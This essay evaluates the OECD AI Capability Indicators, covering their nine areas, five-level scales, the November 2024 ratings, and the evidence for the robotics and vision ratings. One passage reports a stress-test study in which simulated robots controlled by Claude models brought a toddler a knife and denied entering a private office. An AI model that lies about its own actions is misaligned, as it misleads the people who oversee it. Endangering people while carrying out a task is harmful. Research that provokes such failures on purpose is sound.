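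The measure can also mislead when AI succeeds. Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers pay less attention to problems they have already solved. An ability's share could fall just when AI has mastered it, which is when a policy maker would most want to know. Progress can also come in unexpected areas. Tolan and colleagues did not expect AI to affect abilities for dealing with people in the near future, yet within a few years millions of people were asking chatbots for personal advice.

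The counts themselves also look unreliable in places. DRIVE, a small collection of retina photographs, scored higher than ImageNet, the benchmark that made deep learning famous. RACE, a reading test, scored 26 times as high as the better-known SQuAD. This is probably because "drive" and "race" are ordinary English words that appear in many unrelated documents.

Tolan and colleagues offered research intensity as a sensible approximation but warned that it was not necessarily a good guide to future progress. More recent studies, such as *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), rate work tasks directly or use records of what people do with AI. Replacing the document counts with a better measure of what AI can do would not require a new taxonomy, because the links between tasks and abilities would remain usable.

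### Should the areas be human at all?

The OECD argues for using human abilities because they stay fixed while AI changes, and because people understand them. In the opening chapter of the 2021 volume, it argues that a straightforward comparison with human capabilities would make the measures easier to interpret. The comparison would also serve the project's main purpose of finding out how people and AI will complement each other in education and work, which is difficult to do with separate categories for people and machines.

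What people can do with a given ability changes with the tools they have. Hernández-Orallo notes that people remember fewer facts now that they can look them up, and thinks that tests should let them use their usual AI tools, much as many mathematics exams allow calculators. Memory remains a recognisable category, however, and the demands of work are also fairly stable. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) argues that these demands change far more slowly than AI does, so a description of what a job requires remains useful when a new model comes out.

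Critics mainly object that human categories direct attention to the wrong things. Prunty and colleagues point out that O*NET's skills list concentrates on what distinguishes one worker from another, not on the basic capacities that all adults share. Hernández-Orallo adds that AI is acquiring abilities that people have never had, and that a test designed for one population may not measure the same thing in another.

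Much of this criticism applies to human tests and human averages rather than to the areas themselves. Most of Hernández-Orallo's 14 abilities would be familiar to a psychologist, but he wants to measure them differently, with new tests that resist shortcuts and a scale that does not depend on who takes them. Such a scale is hard to create without reference to people. When Prunty and colleagues wrote rating scales for their own list of 18 capabilities, they used the share of people who would reach each level as a guide, from most adults at the bottom to a small minority at the top.

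Areas of human ability can cover weaknesses that people don't have, if somebody tests for them. A test with subtly altered photographs fits under visual processing, even though no person would need to take it. Strengths that people don't have are harder to record. If the top level of a scale describes the best human readers, a system that reads as well as they do gets the same rating as one that can also read a thousand reports in an afternoon. That rating is enough for a minister who wants to know whether AI can read an essay as well as a teacher can, but not for one who wants to know what a school could do with AI that no number of teachers could do in the same time.

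## The OECD AI Capability Indicators: nine areas and five levels

On 3 June 2025 the OECD published its AI Capability Indicators, which divide AI into nine areas. Five are cognitive: language; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other four are social interaction, vision, the manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each area has a five-level scale described in words, much like the levels of PISA and PIAAC, and a rating for the best AI of November 2024. The OECD calls this a beta version and has asked AI researchers and policy makers for comments before it releases a full one.

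### How the experts made the scales

The indicators took five years to develop. The OECD credits 32 experts with writing the scales and another 25 with reviewing them. Some reviewers judged whether the nine areas together covered enough, and others assessed single scales in their own field. Many of these people had already written papers for the 2020 workshop. Forbus and Kyllonen wrote the problem-solving scale, and Hernández-Orallo wrote the metacognition scale with one other expert. The OECD also thanks Ackerman, Avrin, Davis and Rüschoff for reviews or advice.

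Fourteen of the 32 authors worked on the social interaction scale, while Christian Lebiere alone wrote the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, and Elena Messina alone wrote the one for manipulation. Some of the scales are therefore one specialist's view of a field, corrected by reviewers.

The nine areas look like a compromise between the lists that Kyllonen and Hernández-Orallo had proposed. Creativity comes from Kyllonen's list, metacognition from Hernández-Orallo's, and vision from both. The indicators combine Hernández-Orallo's separate entries for memory and learning into one area. Hearing was on both lists but has no scale of its own, although the language scale covers speech.

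The experts also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta release and published later in a technical report. Readers may therefore see either nine or ten indicators mentioned. *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025), a summary on a European Union website about digital skills, counts ten. Consciousness would have fitted poorly with the other nine scales, which describe what a system can do, because researchers disagree about whether anything a system does can settle whether it is conscious. It is also hard to think of an occupation whose description would include consciousness.

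### What a level means

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* defines the two ends of every scale. Level 1 covers abilities AI has had for so long that nobody disputes them, such as finding web pages that match a search. A system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Levels 2 to 4 mark the main steps between them. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, neighbouring levels should differ in kind and not just in degree, so a system that improves from 80% to 90% on a benchmark may well stay at the same level.

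To reach a level, a system must consistently and reliably show most of the aspects in that level's description. In vision, for example, the experts found a few systems with some level 4 capabilities, but none was reliable enough to reach that level.

Ideally, the OECD would have given AI systems and people the same formal tests at every level. Such tests don't exist for many areas, so the experts used whatever evidence they could find, including benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems, and relied on their own judgement for the rest. The OECD's own surveys, PISA and PIAAC, play a much smaller part than in its earlier work, and it now values them mainly as models for designing new tests for AI.

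### The language scale

Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro wrote the language scale. It combines six dimensions: how much of the meaning and style of language a system handles; which modalities it covers (text or speech, understanding or producing); how many languages it supports; how much knowledge it can draw on; how well it reasons; and how it learns. The table condenses the OECD's descriptions.

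| Level | Meaning and style | Modalities and languages | Knowledge and reasoning | Learning | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords | Text input in one language | None | Follows rules written by people | Keyword search on the web |
| 2 | Produces grammatical sentences | Two modalities; the languages with the most data | One body of text; basic problem solving | Needs retraining, perhaps a new design | Analysing the grammar of a sentence |
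| 3 | Reliably gets the meaning right | Most modalities; a variety of languages | Several bodies of text; some logic and social reasoning | Improves through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) | Scoring essays; sorting texts by type |
| 4 | Interprets context appropriately | All modalities; many languages, including some with little data | Knowledge on the scale of the web; analysis of complex subjects | Learns continuously; new versions keep roughly the same design | Dialogue |
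| 5 | Captures nuances of style, tone and humour | Picks up any language from a small amount of data | Up-to-the-minute knowledge; critical thinking in real-life settings | Learns throughout its life without separate training periods | Describing videos; structured reasoning |

The experts rated AI at level 3 because of large language models such as GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. These models only just qualified. They had wide knowledge and worked in many languages, but they reasoned unreliably, made up facts and could not learn from their conversations. Apple's assistant Siri, with much weaker knowledge and reasoning, was at the low end of level 2.

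Invented ratings for the six dimensions show how the rule works in such a case. Suppose a model is at level 3 for meaning, 3 for modalities, 4 for languages, 4 for knowledge, 2 for reasoning and 3 for learning. If every dimension counts equally, the model is rated level 3, because five of the six dimensions, which is most of them, are at level 3 or above and only two are at level 4. Now suppose that developers raise its weakest dimension, reasoning, from 2 to 4. Three of the six dimensions are then at level 4, but that is half rather than most, so the published rating remains 3.

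The word "most" can change a rating, and the OECD is inconsistent about it. Its methods chapter says that AI at a rated level can simulate *all* aspects of the capability. Under that rule, the invented model would get a 2 because of its reasoning, and would reach 3 only after the improvement. The experts explain the real language rating using the more lenient "most" rule.

The OECD's short version of level 3 is also misleading. The full description requires only some forms of problem solving, logic and social reasoning, but the summary table at the front of the report lists "advanced logical and social reasoning ability". Someone who reads only the table will think that language models reason well, although the commentary beneath it identifies poor reasoning as their main limitation.

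The evidence for the scale comes from a sample of half of the roughly 40 types of task that language researchers work on, such as translation, dialogue and answering questions, with one or more major benchmarks for each. This is the best-supported of the five cognitive scales, because researchers have built thousands of language tests. The OECD notes that a type of task may move up the scale over time, because researchers make the shared test for it harder when AI improves.

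Typical tasks help non-specialists picture a level, but they can also mislead. A minister who sees "essay scoring" listed as a typical task at level 3, and AI rated at level 3, will probably conclude that AI can grade essays. But grading also requires the deductive reasoning and problem sensitivity that O*NET lists for teachers, and the language models of 2024 reached level 3 despite weak reasoning. The rating is therefore better evidence that a system can understand an essay than that it can grade one.

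### Problem solving

Forbus and Kyllonen describe a problem's difficulty along four dimensions: the type of solution it requires, the range of alternatives to consider, the amount of expert knowledge involved, and the work of turning a situation into a model one can reason about. The first two mattered most in the early decades of AI. Most of the remaining difficulty comes from the other two, especially from the common sense and social understanding people use to notice a problem.

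An invented example of a delivery firm shows how the OECD's levels follow this progression. At level 1, a system receives the van positions, parcels and deadlines in a formal notation and works out a schedule. At level 2, it can take a description in a logistics engineer's usual terms and predict how queues at the depot will build up and clear during the day. At level 3, it can start from an email in everyday language. At level 4, it could follow a tense staff meeting and work out that the underlying problem is an unfair rota. At level 5, it could deal with the rota, the employment law and the hurt feelings together, since each affects the others.

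For each level, the authors collected five to ten AI benchmarks, tests for people that could be adapted to machines, and example systems where any existed. They gave a rating of 2 to symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit facts and rules. A symbolic planner is given a list of possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each (a van can unload a parcel only where the van is), and searches for a sequence that leads from the present state to the goal. A model checker explores the states a design, such as that of a computer chip, can reach and looks for forbidden ones. Both far outperform people at these narrow tasks.

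Language models did not fit a single level on this scale. They could take in a problem written in ordinary language, as level 3 requires, but the experts considered the models so brittle that they rated them at level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle. The experts thought the same of the preview of OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason step by step before it answers.

The higher rating for planners is debatable, because the description of level 1 mentions planning, scheduling and logical constraints, which are what planners work with. Level 2 suits model checkers better, since they follow a system through many states and transitions. The experts seem to have given credit for superhuman performance on problems of a fairly low level.

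### Creativity

Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi had a less settled concept to work with when they built the creativity scale, since scholars have defined human creativity in a hundred or more ways. They drew on the frameworks of Margaret Boden and Mel Rhodes. Levels 1 to 3 describe what a system produces, which is valuable but imitative at level 1, valuable and new at level 2, and valuable, new and surprising at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 describe how the system works. At level 4 it adapts its work to the occasion about as well as people in general do, and at level 5 it chooses its own aims and matches the world's best creators.

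No comprehensive benchmark for creativity exists, and the specialised ones cover only the lower levels, so the OECD relied mainly on example systems. It based the rating of 3 on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and similar board games by playing against itself and came up with strategies that surprised expert players. The OECD put typical language models at level 2, on the grounds that they recombine what people have already written. The full scale is less definite, because it describes recent general-purpose and image-generating models as surprising but reports a paragraph later that most generative systems struggle to surprise.

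AlphaZero is an odd choice for the top place. The examples of level 1 include replacing an ingredient in a recipe and drawing an object with small changes, neither of which AlphaZero can do. Level 3 also requires a system to integrate ideas across domains, but AlphaZero only plays board games. A chatbot in 2024, however, could draft a passable wedding speech, one of the examples for level 4. The OECD might reply that drafting a speech is easier than making one that is personal, funny and right for the couple. Even so, a system should not reach level 3 on a scale ordered by difficulty if it cannot do the examples for level 1.

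### Metacognition and critical thinking

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen divide it into monitoring one's approach during a task, knowing how likely one is to be right, and recognising which information a problem requires. The second part is called calibration. If a well-calibrated system assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 80 should be correct.

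Unlike the language scale, this one describes tasks instead of systems. Each question in three benchmarks was rated for how much metacognition it demands, and the results of language models were compared with those ratings. One benchmark tests whether a model can tell which pieces of information are necessary to answer a question. Another tests whether it can tell that a fact is probably unknowable, such as what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday. The third tests how it deals with conflicting evidence. General benchmarks served as a check that the comparison was not simply measuring how hard the questions were, since a model may fail a question because it knows too little chemistry rather than because it misjudges what it knows.

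This procedure is the most systematic of the five, but its result was not clear-cut. The OECD's full description of the scale puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3", while its overview puts the most advanced language models at level 2. The difference matters because, in the overview, the ability to judge one's own knowledge begins at level 3.

The examples are also hard to follow. At level 1, a robot has to tell its owner how long it will need to cook a vichyssoise, a cold leek and potato soup, for guests who can't have lactose. At level 5, an assistant has to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse or something similar and email it to Jason. Most readers would expect the reverse order. The ratings cover only the metacognitive part of each task, so the cooking itself should not count. But the robot also has to judge whether it can adapt the recipe and get the ingredients, and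 it is not obvious why that takes less self-knowledge than deciding how similar a file name has to be.

### Knowledge, learning and memory

Lebiere's scale covers the knowledge a system can hold and how it acquires, stores and retrieves that knowledge. Human knowledge includes facts people can state and skills they can only show, such as riding a bicycle. People learn from experience, from watching others and from instruction, and they have several kinds of memory.

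The first three levels follow the order in which computing technologies developed. Level 1 is the database, which retrieves exact records and suits accounting. Level 2 is the search engine, which finds relevant material in loosely organised text. Level 3 is the neural network trained on huge amounts of data, which can summarise a report or write a program but learns nothing new while in use. A level 4 system would keep learning from its surroundings and notice gaps in its knowledge. Housework and looking after elderly people would require these abilities. A level 5 system would combine every kind of knowledge and memory flexibly enough to do scientific research or argue a legal case.

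Lebiere rated systems by analysing their design. He and the OECD also propose future measurements, such as how accurately a system generalises from what it has learned, but the rating of 3 rests on what current designs make possible. Analysing design has an advantage over testing because training on the test questions can raise a model's benchmark score but cannot enable a model with fixed parameters to change them after a conversation.

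But the level then depends on how a system works, while the examples describe what it can do, and these may imply different levels. A model that learns nothing while in use might still do useful scientific research if its training was broad enough and it could keep notes. It would be at level 3 judged by its design and level 5 judged by its work, and a policy maker would presumably care more about the work.

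### The ratings of November 2024

The experts settled all nine ratings in November 2024, so the table below is a historical record, not a guide to current AI. Its last column gives the level of language models alone, where the OECD stated one.

| Area | Rating | Systems that set it | Language models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o and similar models; Sony's robot dog AIBO | 2 |
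| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners and model checkers | 1 |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models | 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | Leading computer vision systems | – |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in factories | – |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | – |

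The OECD wrote that many researchers might disagree with its view of the state of the art or with how it had divided capabilities among the levels. Some of the more serious difficulties come more from the design of the scales than from any single rating.

### A profile that no system had

The best system of any type sets each rating, so the nine ratings together do not describe any single system that existed. No system could write like GPT-4o, plan like a symbolic planner and invent strategies like AlphaZero. The OECD chose this rule because it wanted the scales to cover all of AI, and researchers in different subfields build different kinds of system. It states that the ratings reflect the general state of the art. The rule is sensible for a government that wants to know what is technically possible. A planner that could schedule deliveries better than any person would affect a dispatcher's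 job prospects whether or not it could hold a conversation.

The rule works less well for jobs that need several capabilities at once. A dispatcher also has to understand a driver's phone call and then change the schedule. Language at level 3 and problem solving at level 2 might be enough for this, but only if somebody connects the two systems and the combination works. The OECD acknowledges that a capability shown in a narrow application may be hard to build into a more general system.

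The rule can also conceal progress. If language models had advanced from level 1 to level 2 in problem solving the following year, one general system could have solved problems that specialists previously had to write out in formal notation. That would matter a great deal to employers, but the published rating would have stayed at 2 because planners had already reached that level. A second column for the best general-purpose system, like the one in the table, would have shown the change.

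### Average people and experts

Level 5 is supposed to represent the full human ability, but whose ability that is varies by scale. In vision, it is that of an ordinary sighted person. In manipulation, it is the precision of a skilled worker. In creativity, ordinary people are at level 4, and level 5 requires something like an international bestseller. In problem solving, a level 5 system would combine expertise in science, law, education and medicine. In language, a level 5 system would learn any language during use from a small amount of data, which nearly no human can do.

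The OECD lists this among the limitations it intends to address, but it does not promise to use the same group of people everywhere. It wants either more consistency or deliberate differences that help show what is hard for AI and what is hard for people. Deliberate differences can make sense. Any healthy adult can recognise a cup in bad light, so comparing a vision system with an average person already sets a demanding standard. For creativity, the average person may be too low a standard for policy makers to learn much about the future of novelists and designers.

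Without a fixed comparison, however, it is unclear what reaching the top level would mean. The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities. Hardly any individual would meet this benchmark. It may be reasonable if the standard is everything humans can do collectively, but it is much more demanding than the phrase "human-level" suggests.

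With the indicators, the OECD also gave up the data on people that its education surveys provided. Nobody has placed a representative group of people on the indicators' language scale, so there is no figure for the share of adults at level 3. The levels are easy to confuse with those in PIAAC because both are numbered. Level 3 in PIAAC is a range of test scores, while level 3 in the indicators describes a type of AI system, so a model that has reached one may not have reached the other.

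### Areas that overlap

The indicators overlap a great deal, although Kyllonen had wanted a taxonomy with little overlap. Reasoning is a dimension of the language scale as well as the main subject of the problem-solving scale. From level 3 upwards, problem solving requires an understanding of other people's thoughts and intentions, which also belongs to social interaction. Level 4 in knowledge, learning and memory includes awareness of gaps in one's own knowledge, which is metacognition. Robotic intelligence draws on nearly all the other areas.

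The OECD's experts had reasons for letting the scales overlap. The limits of language are hard to define because people use it for so many things, so the language scale is based on the range of applications that language researchers work on. A full human conversation involves words, gestures, memory and judgement all at once, and a scale that left out everything covered elsewhere would have little left to measure. The OECD still lists managing overlapping capabilities among its next steps.

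Because the scales overlap, a single weakness can lower several ratings. If language models reason badly, this lowers their ratings in language, problem solving and metacognition, and readers may mistake it for three separate weaknesses. Better reasoning could likewise raise all three ratings and look like broad progress. In human test scores, factor analysis can estimate how much separate areas have in common. The OECD has no comparable estimate for its nine scales, so it is unknown how much independent information the ratings provide.

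### Why every rating was 2 or 3

All nine groups of experts arrived at a 2 or a 3, though their subjects were as different as language and robot arms. The OECD explains this as an indirect result of how it built the scales. For each capability, it listed the main steps in development, then put the steps AI had already achieved at the lower levels and the remaining ones at the upper levels. Level 1 was for problems solved long ago, and levels 4 and 5 were generally for what AI could not yet do reliably, so the best current systems were almost bound to fall in the middle.

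PISA's levels, by contrast, depend on the difficulty of the questions, so students could score almost anywhere on the scale. If the OECD had used its AI indicator method in 2015, it would probably have rated that year's language technology at level 2 or 3 as well.

This weakens the OECD's conclusion from the ratings that AI was still well behind humans on every scale. The descriptions of levels 4 and 5 do support the more modest conclusion that, in each area, people could do things that AI could not do reliably. But the ratings don't show how far behind AI was, because the OECD decided how much of the remaining distance each level would cover. For the same reason, they don't show that AI was closer to people in vision, at level 3, than in manipulation, at level 2.

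The OECD chose this design to show outsiders how AI develops, from what it could do in the past to what it might do one day. Current AI sits roughly in the middle of the five levels, which leaves room to record progress. The method also produces a readable account of what is missing in each area, which is more informative than the rating. Somebody planning a hospital learns little from a level 2 rating for manipulation, but would find it useful to know that unloading a dishwasher is a level 4 task and helping a person to dress is a level 5 task.

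The risk is greatest when researchers calculate with the levels. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper, compares the nine ratings with the requirements of occupations and builds an index from the gaps. A one-level gap in language may represent a very different amount of remaining work from a one-level gap in manipulation, because the scales are not constructed to make the two equal.

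## Monitoring collaboration and physical movement

Four of the nine areas involve dealing with other people or acting in the physical world: social interaction, vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. Borrowed tests are least helpful for these areas. Education surveys take place at a desk, and Greiff and Dörendahl advise against giving AI any test item that requires a physical action. Outside vision, computer science also has few benchmarks. In *Assessing artificial intelligence capabilities*, Avrin reports that his laboratory had carried out more than 950 AI evaluations since 2008 but had never tested a system's understanding of emotions or other minds, possibly because no client had asked.

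### What tests of human collaboration offer

PISA's 2015 test of collaborative problem solving measures how well one person works with others. In a sample item that Greiff and Dörendahl describe, the student joins computer agents in a chat to gather information about Xandar, an invented country. The student must reach a shared understanding of the problem with the agents, agree on a plan and carry it out. Students choose their replies from a list and the agents follow a script, so every student gets comparable partners. With real classmates, a student's score would depend on their teammates.

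This design makes the test fair to students but weak as a test of AI. A language model that picks the most cooperative of four replies has recognised cooperation in text, which is partly a reading skill. It might still fail to ask for missing information when that question isn't listed as an option, or to notice that a colleague has stopped contributing.

Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, scored 192 groups of two to five people on joint tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, much as individuals do on mental tests, and a single factor accounted for more than 40% of the differences between groups. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and took roughly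 equal turns in conversation. This factor was only weakly related to the members' individual intelligence. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, disputed this with their own experiments, in which individual intelligence explained most of a group's success.

Whoever is right, Woolley's method would work for a team that includes AI, because it needs only the team's results. But the score measures the whole team, so it can't go into a single system's capability profile, where a low score might be due only to weak partners.

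The psychologist Filip De Fruyt studies social and emotional skills such as empathy, cooperation and staying calm under pressure. He helped develop SENNA, a questionnaire that groups these skills into five broad areas resembling the main dimensions of personality. Brazilian students rate how well statements about everyday behaviour describe them, drawing on years of experience of themselves. But a language model's answer that it stays calm in arguments is poor evidence of how it will behave in one. The list of skills is therefore more useful for AI than the questionnaire, since observers could rate the same skills from a system's behaviour.

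### The social interaction scale

The OECD's social interaction scale starts from the most demanding case, in which people with bodies and distinct identities interact over a long time. Three of its seven dimensions describe this context: embodiment (whether the system has a body), social memory and identity. The other four are skills: social communication, handling emotions, social perception and social problem solving. The table condenses the descriptions.

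| Level | Body, memory and identity | Social skills | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic movements; fixed memory and identity | Gives scripted responses | Detecting that somebody is there |
| 2 | Simple movements that express emotion; recalls events | Detects emotion from tone and context; reuses past solutions | Recognising a particular person |
| 3 | Consistent personality that develops with experience | Reads body language and infers intentions | Taking turns at a road junction |
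| 4 | Gestures suited to the situation; a clear role in a group | Understands motives, ambiguity and the strength of emotions | Deciding when to interrupt a group |
| 5 | Unlimited memory; fits into any social setting | Anticipates how groups will behave and solves the most complex social problems | Learning new social norms |

The scale's seven dimensions do not include teamwork. Level 3 includes managing simple group dynamics, but the scale does not measure whether the system helps a group get more done. An assistant that is pleasant to talk to but never shares what it has learned could therefore rate higher than a blunt one that keeps a project on schedule.

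Few benchmarks were available, so the paper places well-known AI systems on each dimension as illustrations. It also notes that people tend to believe a machine is responding to them socially even when it isn't, a difficulty that language and vision tests don't have. A test that asks users whether a robot understood them may mostly measure how willing they are to think so.

Making embodiment part of the OECD's scale is contestable. Plenty of human collaboration takes place by email, and a telephone counsellor needs great social skill but no gestures. *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (2024) treats the degree of embodiment as one of several ways social situations differ, along with setting and timescale. On this view, researchers could rate a system separately for written conversations and in-person meetings. On the OECD's scale, a text-only system that became an excellent negotiator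 would still get a lower rating because it has no body.

The best argument for including physical movement is that models that behave well in text may not do so when they control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but they behaved much worse with the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and in 62 of 100 Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office when it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these are not rates to expect in a home.

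They attribute much of the problem to the models' failure to understand their surroundings. Bringing a knife to a toddler may therefore be a mistake of vision rather than of social judgement, and the OECD's scales would count these two kinds of mistake in different areas. Denying a known or suspected entry is harder to explain as a failure to understand the surroundings. Whatever the cause, a rating based on written conversation would have been much too reassuring about the robot.

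### A chatbot and a robot dog at the same level

In November 2024 the experts rated both GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2. According to the OECD, GPT-4o had strong social memory but no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. AIBO had a body, some sense of identity and basic perception, but it was worse at solving social problems. The OECD does not publish a rating for each dimension, so readers can't check how such different profiles led to the same number. GPT-4o also did not meet part of the level 2 description because it could not combine movements to express emotions.

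Suppose a care home manager wants companions for two residents. One would like help replying to a difficult letter from her son. The other has dementia and likes an animal that comes when he calls. GPT-4o could help the first, and the robot dog AIBO might please the second. The two systems have the same rating, but swapping them would help neither resident.

The shared rating also makes progress hard to interpret. An engineer could connect a language model to a robot dog, producing a system with a body, a good memory and better conversation. That system might come close to level 3 even if neither part had improved. A forecaster who saw only the rating rise would not know whether researchers had made a discovery or joined two existing products. Seven separate ratings would make this much clearer, and the assessment already uses seven dimensions.

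### Grading the setting instead of the movement

Tests of human dexterity mainly measure movement. The Purdue Pegboard, long used to select factory workers, counts how many pins a person can place in a row of holes in 30 seconds. It doesn't measure whether people can find the pins, because every candidate can be expected to do so. An industrial robot could probably outscore every candidate if the pins were always in the same place.

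The OECD's three scales for seeing and moving mainly grade how much variety and disorder a system can handle, including objects that change position, as this condensed version of the OECD's descriptions shows.

| Level | Vision | Manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One task in fixed conditions (scanning barcodes) | Simple rigid objects in known positions (putting cereal boxes into cases) | Repetitive work in a fully known setting (basic factory assembly) |
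| 2 | A specialised task with some variation (detecting faces) | Varied objects placed at random within a region (putting toy blocks into a container) | Predefined tasks in a partly structured setting (picking fruit) |
| 3 | Several tasks with known variations (guiding a self-driving car) | Moderate clutter and slippery or shiny surfaces (setting a table) | Tasks with several loosely defined steps (helping to assemble furniture) |
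| 4 | Many tasks despite large changes in light and appearance (kitchen work) | Heavy clutter, soft objects and moving parts (unloading a dishwasher) | Long tasks in changing surroundings (cooking with whatever is available) |
| 5 | Everything a person can see, in any conditions | Any setting, with a skilled person's speed and precision (helping someone dress) | Complex tasks with unclear goals and ethical choices (assisting a disabled person at home) |

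Moving a cup from a table to a shelf could appear at several levels of the manipulation scale. It is level 1 if the cup always stands on the same mark, level 2 if it may stand anywhere within a small area, and level 3 or 4 if the robot has to find it among plates and reach past a bottle. The arm may make nearly the same movement each time. The scale includes some properties of the movement, such as force and turning an object within the hand, but the levels differ mainly in the robot's surroundings.

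This is a sensible choice for forecasting effects on jobs. Employers have long been able to buy fast and precise robots, but disorder kept those robots out of kitchens and hospital wards. The OECD also points out that a level 2 robot can already affect jobs where a firm can standardise its objects and surroundings, as in a factory. A warehouse owner, for example, might install new shelving that turns the work into a level 2 task instead of waiting for a level 4 robot.

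The three scales barely cover walking, balancing or climbing. Robotic intelligence has six dimensions, none of which is movement: the complexity of the task, how abstractly it is defined, the social interaction it requires, the ethical issues it raises, the complexity of the environment, and uncertainty. Avrin's laboratory has tested movement, using distance walked and success rates to measure how well machines climb stairs, cross stepping stones and walk along a beam. A humanoid robot that learned to run up a scaffold would interest a construction firm, but the indicators have no obvious place to record that ability.

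The descriptions of the settings are not always accurate. The OECD gives the robotic vacuum cleaner as an example of robotic intelligence at level 1, which covers static and fully known surroundings, but a living room can contain a moving dog or an unexpected object on the floor, such as a sock.

### How much evidence the ratings had

Vision has the most evidence of the four areas. Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600, choosing ones that did their own task fairly reliably. Half performed at level 2, many were at levels 1 and 3, three reached level 4 and none level 5. The researchers also divided vision into 32 component capabilities, such as locating objects and analysing motion. About a third of these were at level 2, with many at levels 1 and 3 and a few at level 4 or below level 1. The OECD takes both results as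 evidence for an overall rating of 3.

The distribution of applications partly reflects what customers needed. A postcode reader is at level 1 because a sorting office doesn't need it to recognise faces as well. This matters little for the OECD's rating, which is based on the best system rather than the typical one. The decision not to award level 4 is therefore a judgement about the three applications at that level, and the other 117 have little bearing on it.

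The component ratings came from a reading of the literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT 4o's answers. Asking a language model how good computer vision is may be a quick way to summarise published opinion, but it doesn't test computer vision. The literature probably overlapped with the model's training text, so agreement between the two sources would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent experiments.

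Less evidence was available for the robot scales. Elena Messina found 11 benchmark tasks for manipulation, all at the lower levels, and nothing that covered levels 4 or 5 comprehensively. The robotic intelligence scale relied on competitions, published studies, workshops and interviews.

### Testing the parts and the whole

Avrin advises testing both single abilities and complete tasks, which for robots means using two kinds of benchmark. A functionality benchmark tests one component, such as obstacle detection, that is useless by itself. A task benchmark tests whether the whole robot achieves something useful, by whatever means. One such task is fetching an object, which requires the robot to know its own location, find its way, avoid obstacles, and recognise and grasp the object.

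His laboratory's evaluation of weeding robots included both, testing how well the robots could tell crops from weeds, how accurately their tools could strike, and how well the complete robot weeded. Suppose, for example, that a robot recognises 95% of weeds and its tool hits 90% of the targets it receives. If the two kinds of error are independent, the robot should remove about 86% of the weeds (0.95 × 0.90). If it removes only 60% in the field, the problem is in how the parts work together. Perhaps the robot has rolled past the weed by the time the tool comes down. A developer with only the field result might waste time improving the camera.

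Recent robots are harder to test one component at a time. A vision-language-action model converts camera images and written instructions directly into movements, so it may have no separate recognition component to test. Avrin foresaw this problem with systems that learn a whole task end to end. One partial substitute is to withhold information from the complete system and see what changes. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that researchers did this on RoboColiseum, a simulated testing platform. When they removed feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. The larger effect, which success rates alone would not show, was that the average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58.

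Avrin ranks physical test sites best for realism but worst for cost, repeatability and the range of situations they can cover, while simulators have the opposite strengths. Range is especially important for AI because a system may drive well in two situations and fail in one that looks halfway between them. A human driving test can take less than an hour because people's behaviour is fairly stable from one street to the next, but a test that short is much weaker evidence of an AI system's ability.

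### Robots in late 2026

On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model. Its best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. One model kept track of the workflow while another controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

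This is solid support for level 2 in manipulation, whose typical tasks include handling materials in a controlled factory. Picking from a loose bin goes some way towards level 3, because the brackets are irregular and lie at all angles. But the parts and containers were known in advance, and the model had been given further training. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports that the chief executive of Apptronik, the robot's maker, said a few weeks of this training had improved performance considerably. He added that performance dropped only slightly on the real production line, which suggests that the result did not depend on laboratory conditions. The result does not show how well the robot would handle a new part.

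Google DeepMind has not disclosed the number of trials, how long they took or the pace of the line. If the 96% came from 25 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%, while 1,000 attempts would narrow that range to about 95% to 97%. If the 96% refers to single brackets rather than full containers, a robot filling a container with ten brackets would get all ten right only about 66% of the time (0.96^10), assuming that the errors are independent.

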